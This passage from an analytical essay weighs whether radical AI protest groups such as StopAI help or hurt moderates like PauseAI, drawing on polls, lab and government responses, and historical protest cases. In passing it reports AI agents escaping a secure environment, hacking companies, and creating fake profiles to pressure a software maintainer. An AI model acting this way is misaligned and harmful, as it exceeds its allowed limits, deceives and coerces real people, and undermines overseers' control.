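Leicht accepts that radical flanks can help moderates, but only if outsiders see the moderates as clearly distinct. Leicht doubts that outsiders would see this distinction in AI, because the public knows little about the subject, opponents will blame every mistake on the whole field, and the movement and the policy groups would probably share funders. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, is PauseAI's largest single funder and also funds other safety projects.

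Leicht gave this warning before the lockdown and the attack on Altman's home, and both events fit it fairly well. Reporters asked about PauseAI and StopAI together, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that industry-backed political groups label the whole AI safety community "doomers". Elmore expects the confusion to fade as people learn more about AI. StopAI has also broken so openly with the moderates that a journalist who looks into it will find a real difference, but it is unclear how many voters and legislators will look.

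Leicht's advice may also have come too late to prevent a radical flank. Kirchner and Reichstadter met through PauseAI, so PauseAI did help to produce one. But people who expect a technology to kill them don't need an organisation to start a hunger strike. If funders abandoned PauseAI, StopAI would not necessarily disappear, and moderates might lose the only lawful group that can offer such people something to do.

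Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab thinks a radical flank can raise an issue's salience so that "all boats rise", but that violence can tarnish the whole movement. Rogers cites Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads in 2021 to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked the blockades, and the group said it had failed. Social Change Lab nevertheless credits it with drawing so much attention to insulation that moderate groups won policy changes. But gas prices were rising steeply at the time, which would have made people think about insulation anyway.

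Rogers sees another difficulty for the AI movement. The goal of limiting warming holds climate groups together even though they disagree about nearly everything else, but screenwriters, neighbours of data centres and people who fear extinction have no such goal in common. A roadblock for home insulation directs people towards a policy that moderates can offer. It is much less clear which moderates would benefit when students occupy a lobbying office over jobs and water.

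### What the figures show so far

Goldman, Morgan, Transformer and PauseAI cite no polls taken before and after any of these events, so they leave open whether the lockdown, the attack or the blockades changed how the public sees the moderates or how many people want a pause.

Other opinion data don't fill this gap. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's surveys of the British public, the share who said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in the next survey, two years later. That rise is hard to attribute to protest, because AI models changed a great deal between the surveys and StopAI was a small group in California. PauseAI says most people already support a pause. If so, its demand is less radical than it looks to ministers, but that wouldn't show that protest had persuaded the public.

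Even well-timed polls could miss an effect. If pollsters question 1,000 people before an event and a different 1,000 afterwards, chance alone can easily shift the result by four percentage points. That is more than the rise in support for Friends of the Earth around Just Stop Oil's motorway blockade. Most people have also probably never heard of PauseAI, so a general poll would include few people with an opinion of it to change.

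There is a little evidence about access to politicians. Three months after the lockdown at OpenAI, eight members of the European Parliament (MEPs) attended PauseAI's conference in Brussels, which an MEP hosted. The lockdown evidently did not keep them away, though many of those present may not have known about it. There is also no sign that the MEPs came because of StopAI. A politician saying that PauseAI seemed reasonable next to people who chain doors would be evidence of a contrast effect, but Bricmont asked for more public support, not for more moderate allies.

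Kaufmyn's imprisonment is the best single example of attention passing from radicals to moderates. Democracy Now!, a left-leaning American news programme, played a short recording of Kaufmyn speaking from jail, then interviewed Leahy of ControlAI at length about superintelligence and what Congress should do. The presenters described ControlAI as a group that briefs lawmakers. But they might have invited Leahy anyway, because AI agents at OpenAI had recently broken out of a secure environment and hacked another company. The programme's audience probably also sympathises with protesters, and the German media study found a contrast effect only among readers of that kind.

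Turnout at PauseAI's protests has grown from a handful of people at the first one in May 2023 to a few dozen at one in London in the summer of 2025 and about 300 at the London march of February 2026, which Transformer describes as the largest AI protest in Britain up to then. The lockdown did not prevent this growth, but nobody knows how large the march would have been without it. Pull the Plug's followers and the rapid spread of AI could explain the increase.

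In the early summer of 2026, after the attack on Altman's home, about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer for PauseAI. Recruitment had not collapsed, but PauseAI has not said how many people applied in the months before the attack. Until its email campaign that year, it could not count how many people took part in its actions.

Haines judged the civil rights movement by its income. The same test is not yet possible here, because PauseAI has not published a breakdown that would show whether donations rose or fell after the lockdown or the attack. It spent less than $600,000 between 2023 and mid-2026, when it had enough money to last until October. This shortage is not in itself a sign that StopAI has tainted it, since PauseAI was poor before StopAI existed. Large donors may prefer other work. FLI planned to spend $100,000 a month on online content about AI safety, which in six months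 would exceed what PauseAI spent over those three years.

Social Change Lab has also found that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, as Transformer reported in March 2026. This may help campaigners choose a subject, but it does not show whether reading about StopAI makes people think better or worse of PauseAI.

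## How AI labs and governments have responded, and how far the earlier cases apply

Without polls taken around the blockades and the attack on Sam Altman's home, the best evidence of their effect is how companies, prosecutors and politicians responded. A radical flank is only one possible cause of those responses. Moderate groups may have had some influence on their own, and in 2026 AI systems alarmed politicians who had probably never heard of StopAI.

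### What the labs did about the protesters

Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not respond to the hunger strikers outside their offices in 2025. The bargaining model predicts this, because the strikes interrupted no work and a concession would have affected the companies' main business. A positive flank effect could still have occurred if either company had offered a moderate group a smaller concession, such as a promise about testing, but there is no sign that either did.

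Hours after the attack on his home in April 2026, Altman posted a photograph of his husband and their toddler, hoping it would deter the next attacker. According to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), he wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Business Today (2026) reports that he also mentioned a recent "incendiary article" about him and thought he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". He announced no change of policy, and his sympathy was not a concession, because he had been warning about the dangers of advanced AI since before OpenAI existed.

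Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, used the attack against the company's critics. He said that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences", according to Gizmodo. He was trying to discredit moderates by association, as the British energy secretary did with a remark tying the Labour Party to Just Stop Oil.

AI executives, as well as activists, have frightened the public. Fortune (2026) traces part of the backlash to executives' forecasts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, expected most white-collar tasks to be automated within 18 months. In an NBC News poll, 26 percent of American voters had a positive view of AI and 46 percent a negative one. Amodei instead attributes the backlash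 to a general distrust of companies and governments.

Companies also bought more protection. Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures* quotes Rory Moran, who oversees executive security at the firm United Security, describing "a clear uptick" in demand. Several kinds of threat drove this demand. *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports gunfire at Altman's home within three days of the firebomb, though the authorities attributed only the firebomb to hatred of AI. The Wall Street Journal reports that five days after the firebomb, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that an executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. Days before the firebomb, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, someone had fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who backed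 a data centre. Opposition to a data centre has little to do with the fear of extinction that motivates StopAI, so companies would have wanted more guards even if StopAI had never formed.

### Anthropic's monitoring of activists

Such precautions can also affect lawful groups, as repression did in other movements. In September 2026, Daniel Boguslaw wrote in The American Prospect that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development.

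Part of the evidence is an Anthropic job advertisement for an intelligence specialist, at $180,000 to $230,000 a year, to track threats that included "activism" along with terrorism, crime and foreign governments' targeting of the AI sector. Most of the rest comes from a podcast. Keon Ellison, who manages Anthropic's security operations centre, said that a contractor called Samdesk had given the company an hour's warning that organisers had moved a protest forward. Anthropic then took a visiting executive into a hotel through a service entrance. Another Anthropic manager described a move to "predictive and preventative" work, which Boguslaw calls "pre-crime" policing.

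Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's request for comment. In July it had told The Wall Street Journal that it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process" to notice escalation early. Ulaş (2026) reports that the company rejects the accusations in *Yapay Zekâ Devinden Tartışma Yaratan Hamle*, a Turkish report on the investigation.

The evidence shows that Anthropic monitors protests and tracks people it considers dangerous, but not that it keeps files on people who merely protest, which would be more serious. Checking for planned demonstrations outside an executive's hotel is ordinary security work, but listing activism next to terrorism is harder to defend.

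The dates suggest that radicals did not cause Anthropic's monitoring. Boguslaw dates the podcast to 2025, and Ellison said the protest happened the year before, so Anthropic was watching demonstrations before StopAI chained OpenAI's doors in February 2025. The organisers had changed the time because of a permit problem, so their protest was probably lawful. Later attacks may have led Anthropic to expand its monitoring, but it was watching moderates before there was much of a radical flank.

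Anthropic also reported a man to the San Francisco police after he told its chatbot, Claude, that he had bought a rifle and had Amodei "in his sights". The company refused to show the police the messages, citing its policy. The man later said he had been joking, and the police did not arrest him. In Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman sympathises with the company, which could be liable if it ignored a real threat. But he expects that the more people hate AI companies, the more pressure the companies will feel to report people who have done nothing wrong. If he is right, attacks on executives will lead the police to visit some harmless critics.

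Governments have so far acted only against individuals. Prosecutors used existing law to charge the suspect in the Altman case with attempted murder and to take Kaufmyn to trial. Legislators have not passed a law that cites these events and restricts lawful protest, as Parliament did after the campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences.

Boguslaw fears that this could change if the government designates AI as critical infrastructure, because officials might then treat opposition as a security threat. Americans for Responsible Innovation is one of the groups asking for the designation. Boguslaw counts it among AI's boosters, but it also lobbies for safety rules. So a moderate group may be helping to create a legal tool that the government could use against the radicals, and perhaps against other moderates.

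### Incidents and a resignation

Politicians have responded much more to what AI systems did. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests. In August the British government's AI Security Institute reported that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had targeted real people and organisations during a test. One agent created fake online profiles and used them to pressure a maintainer of an open-source software project.

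The Office of Rep. Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic on 10 August to ask about these incidents, and again on 2 September to call the company's answer "insufficient". The congressman wanted to see logs and to know how often a model used inside the company had acted outside the limits set for it. The incidents are enough to explain the letters, and politicians would probably have asked the same questions if nobody had protested.

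On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that some of his colleagues believed AI could threaten human life by the end of the decade (Associated Press, 2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the head of Anthropic's alignment science work, who still works there, agreed that AI could kill humanity and put the chance at over 10 percent in the next decade. By the following afternoon politicians from both parties were expressing alarm. Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks (City AM, *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*).

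Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had given the same warning before. Reichstadter gave it during his hunger strike, and Anthropic ignored him. Coxon had two advantages. Lab staff work with models weeks before the public sees them, so their warnings may reflect things outsiders do not know. Washington was also worried by then, because OpenAI's models had recently caused a security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

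Resigning is lawful and obstructs nobody, so the episode is better evidence for moderate methods than for a radical flank. The protests outside might have influenced Coxon or the colleagues who agreed with him, but only their own testimony could show this. Politicians might also have found Coxon more credible by comparison with the people chaining doors, though his job already gave him credibility.

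### Lab leaders who want to slow down

By September 2026, the heads of some labs publicly supported slower development, which moderate groups had long wanted. Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that the companies could discuss safety. Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors.

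This is unlikely to be a radical flank effect. If the labs had wanted to placate activists, they would have negotiated with a moderate group and announced a commitment. Instead, their leaders made the proposal themselves and mostly asked the government to act. The summer's incidents gave them a reason to do so. The labs also have a commercial interest, since in a general slowdown no lab would need to spend heavily to keep up with the others. PauseAI and the safety researchers made the idea familiar, so moderate advocacy probably deserves some credit too.

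The lawsuit shows an obstacle that opponents of GM food did not face. Competition between supermarkets helped those campaigners, but competition between AI labs discourages labs from making concessions, because a lab that stops training new models loses customers to the labs that continue.

In the earlier worked example, conceding cost the firm $40 million and the moderates' threat was worth $15 million, so the firm gave in if doing so would end a radical campaign costing it more than $25 million. Suppose that conceding alone also sent $60 million of business to rivals. Conceding would then cost $100 million, and the campaign would have to cost the firm more than $85 million. If the rivals all conceded together, the firm would not lose that business, and the threshold would return to $25 million. A movement that wants labs to slow down may therefore gain more from a lawful way for them to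 agree to do so together than from a much more damaging blockade.

### The elections of November 2026

According to Transformer, campaign groups that favour AI safety rules did well in the American elections of November 2026, and industry-backed groups did poorly. It judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Any such law would still need President Trump's signature.

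Moderate advocacy explains this better than a radical flank does, because endorsing candidates and paying for advertisements are conventional tactics. But Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so a group that mostly backed Democrats would have looked successful whatever voters thought of AI. Candidates in both parties talked about AI mainly in connection with jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, and those worries do not depend on StopAI or on fear of extinction.

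The result is more informative about taint, which Leicht had expected to spread to the whole field. Seven months after the firebomb, safety groups still did well, though they might have done better without the attack.

### Harrison's estimates

Opponents of earlier technologies sometimes won, and activists often cite those cases as precedents. Harrison made the most explicit comparison with AI in 2023, partly in answer to a book in which Suleyman argued that societies have never held back a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or printing, for long. Harrison replied that individual tinkerers developed most of those technologies, while a few very rich companies are developing AI amid rivalry between the United States and China. The fairer comparison is with technologies that had similar forces behind them and similar reasons for restraint. Harrison added that a delay can be valuable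 even if a technology spreads in the end.

Harrison estimated how much protest changed the probability of the outcome in each case. An estimate of 30 percentage points means, for example, that the outcome had a 70 percent chance with protest and 40 percent without it.

| Outcome | Harrison's estimate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Stricter British emissions targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| End of Harvard's geoengineering test, SCoPEx | 30–60 |
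| European halt on approving GM crops | 30–50 |
| President Reagan's move towards a nuclear weapons freeze, 1980s | 20–40 |
| German closure of nuclear power stations, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| End of the British geoengineering test, SPICE | 10–30 |
| National bans on ozone-destroying CFC gases, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Nuclear arms treaties after the freeze campaign | 5–15 |
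| Sweden giving up its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

These are one researcher's judgements. Harrison spent two to four hours reading about most cases, though far longer on GM crops. Such quick work is prone to error, and Harrison dates the Swedish letter against SCoPEx a year late. Harrison also chose cases where protest might have mattered, so the table cannot show how often protest fails.

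The estimates also do not measure a radical flank effect, because each compares a world with protest to one without. The highest estimate is for Extinction Rebellion, which blocked roads, but the nuclear freeze campaign relied on petitions, referendums and lawful marches. Harrison thinks Extinction Rebellion's demand for net-zero emissions by 2025 helped make the government's 2050 target politically acceptable. That would be an effect of radical demands, but such demands did not help moderates in experiments by Simpson and colleagues.

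The estimates of protest's influence are lower for international agreements than for national decisions. Harrison credits the freeze campaign with 20 to 40 points for Reagan's change of direction but only 5 to 15 for the treaties that followed, and the figures for CFCs show a similar gap. PauseAI and StopAI both want an international agreement, which on Harrison's figures is the kind of result that protest has influenced least.

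Governments had other reasons to sign those agreements. American officials expected the treaty on CFCs to prevent so many cancers that it would have been worth signing even if no other country had, and the chemical company DuPont had substitutes to sell. Harrison acknowledges that AI labs have no comparable substitute.

### What has changed since 2023

Harrison thought GM crops were the most useful precedent, because powerful firms were selling a new and profitable technology that had not yet caused a disaster. Harrison concluded from the European movement's success that protest could help bring about a temporary American halt to AI development, but that this would be hard in the short run.

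The main obstacle for the AI pause movement in 2023 was a lack of political allies. Green parties held office in several European countries during the GM dispute, but it was unclear in 2023 whether any policymaker supported an AI pause. The movement has more allies now. Members of both houses of the British Parliament have signed ControlAI's statement on extinction, Senator Chris Murphy was among the politicians alarmed by Coxon's warning, and the 2026 elections favoured safety groups. However, alarmed politicians may not vote for a halt, and no governing party has adopted one as policy.

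Harrison's second uncertainty was whether some event would mobilise the public, as mad cow disease had against GM food. The hacking incidents of 2026 involved AI systems acting outside their limits, so they are much more relevant to the movement's argument than a cattle disease was to the case against genetic engineering. But they harmed few people directly, and most voters may care more about their electricity bills.

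Other changes have made the comparison less encouraging for opponents of AI, who can no longer assume that the GM industry was the stronger adversary. In 2023, OpenAI was worth about $30 billion and Anthropic about $5 billion. Harrison believed then that biotechnology companies had probably spent more on lobbying in the 1990s than AI companies were spending, but warned that this could quickly change. Anthropic has since listed on the stock market, OpenAI has a lobbying office in Washington, and industry-backed groups spend money on elections.

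Harrison also described a movement without a confrontational wing, and advised it to avoid sabotage, consider disrupting prominent events, and beware of alienating sympathetic staff at the labs. The movement now has such a wing, so the risk of alienating staff is no longer hypothetical.

### How the technologies compare

| Feature | Nuclear power | GM crops in Europe | Geoengineering tests | Advanced AI |
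|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can say no | courts, licensing agencies, governments | supermarkets, food companies, governments | host institutions, universities, city councils | national governments, and local councils for data centres |
| What happens if the target gives way | the company buys or makes other electricity | shops sell other ingredients | other teams seldom take over | other labs continue |
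| Rivalry between states | some, over energy supply | mostly over trade | little so far | strong, mainly between the US and China |
| Benefits to users | electricity, also available from other sources | none that shoppers could see | none yet | direct and frequent |
| Regulatory discretion | varied between countries | wide, because a minority of governments could block approvals | wide, because few specific rules existed | wide in the US, but with few formal procedures for objectors |
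| Sympathisers inside | some scientists and trade unionists | few in the companies | many scientists | many, including safety staff |

Giving in would hurt AI labs more than it hurt the supermarkets or the Swedish Space Corporation, because AI is the labs' main business. In 2023 Harrison also doubted that boycotts would work, because AI has many uses and many models are free. The bargaining mechanism is therefore weaker for AI than for GM food, whatever the radicals do.

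Data centres are the exception, because local politicians can refuse them. The Week's *AI* reports that Americans stopped or delayed $64 billion worth of data centres in two years, and that voters in Festus, Missouri, removed politicians who had approved one. In spring 2026, Maine was expected to become the first state to ban them. These campaigns resemble the fights at Wyhl and Plogoff, where residents opposed one site for local reasons. A company can build a refused data centre elsewhere, so a local victory may raise its costs without stopping development.

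The American government can act faster than any council. *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* (Uren, 2026) describes how Anthropic released two models in June 2026 and withdrew them within the week during a dispute with the government over how the company managed releases. So the government can stop a model, at least for a time. The dispute led to the withdrawal, and protesters had no obvious part in it.

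International rivalry makes this power harder to direct towards a pause, because a government that stops its own labs may fear that another country's labs will overtake them. It also makes repression more likely, since officials who consider AI vital to national security have reason to treat a blockade as more than trespassing. Harrison argues that such fears are not decisive and points to Kazakhstan, where a mass movement forced the Soviet authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests planned for 1989. Sweden gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 1968. But by Harrison's account Swedish leaders doubted that a small arsenal would deter anyone and thought it too expensive, and the United States paid to help Kazakhstan disarm. Many American and Chinese officials believe AI will decide their countries' future, whereas neither the Swedish nor the Kazakh government believed this about the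 weapons it gave up.

AI's usefulness strengthens taint, because people may resent activists who want to take away something they use. Harrison answers that a halt to training new models would leave existing ones in place, and that in 2023 people who used AI more often were also more worried about it. That is a reasonable reply for PauseAI, which wants to stop more powerful systems, but it is harder to make for protesters who oppose AI in general, and the public may not distinguish between the two groups.

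Grandy and Hiatt found that protest helped formal objectors only where regulators had wide discretion, but this is also difficult to apply to AI. American officials have wide discretion over AI, which should favour moderates. However, objectors to a dam could make a specific request through a public procedure, and there is no equivalent for a new AI model. An official who wanted to settle with the moderates would first have to decide who they were and what to offer them. A licensing law could create such a procedure, but if it left officials little discretion, radical protest might hurt the moderates.

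### Safety staff

The largest difference from the earlier cases is that many people inside the labs share the movement's fears. In Harrison's comparison, opponents of GM crops had no allies within Monsanto. Employees can also put pressure on a company in ways that protesters cannot. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against a military contract, and within months Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

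Staff who threaten to resign or strike also avoid the main weakness of the bargaining mechanism, because they can call off their own threat when they get what they want. Such a threat hurts a company that depends on a few researchers who are hard to replace. Moderates inside the labs may therefore need a radical flank less than moderates elsewhere do.

Radicals could strengthen the position of worried employees by making managers eager to keep the support of respected staff, but they could also weaken it by urging those employees to quit. At a protest against OpenAI's military contract, people chanted "Quit your job!" and chalked the slogan on the street, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*. If the most worried employees do quit, the lab may be left with people who worry less. Coxon drew attention by leaving, but the colleague who agreed with him stayed and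 could still influence Anthropic's safety research.

Employees who stay may turn against the movement. In experiments by Feinberg and colleagues, extreme tactics made even people who were not the protesters' targets identify less with the protesters. A safety researcher who has to pass a chained door, or who hears that a stranger threatened to kill everyone at the company, has more reason than most to reject the protesters. A manager who dislikes the researcher's advice could also associate it with the protesters.

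There is little evidence of this so far. StopAI's outburst at the effective altruism conference is very unlikely to have won over the audience there, but AI researchers still joined the demonstration at Anthropic's headquarters in November 2026.
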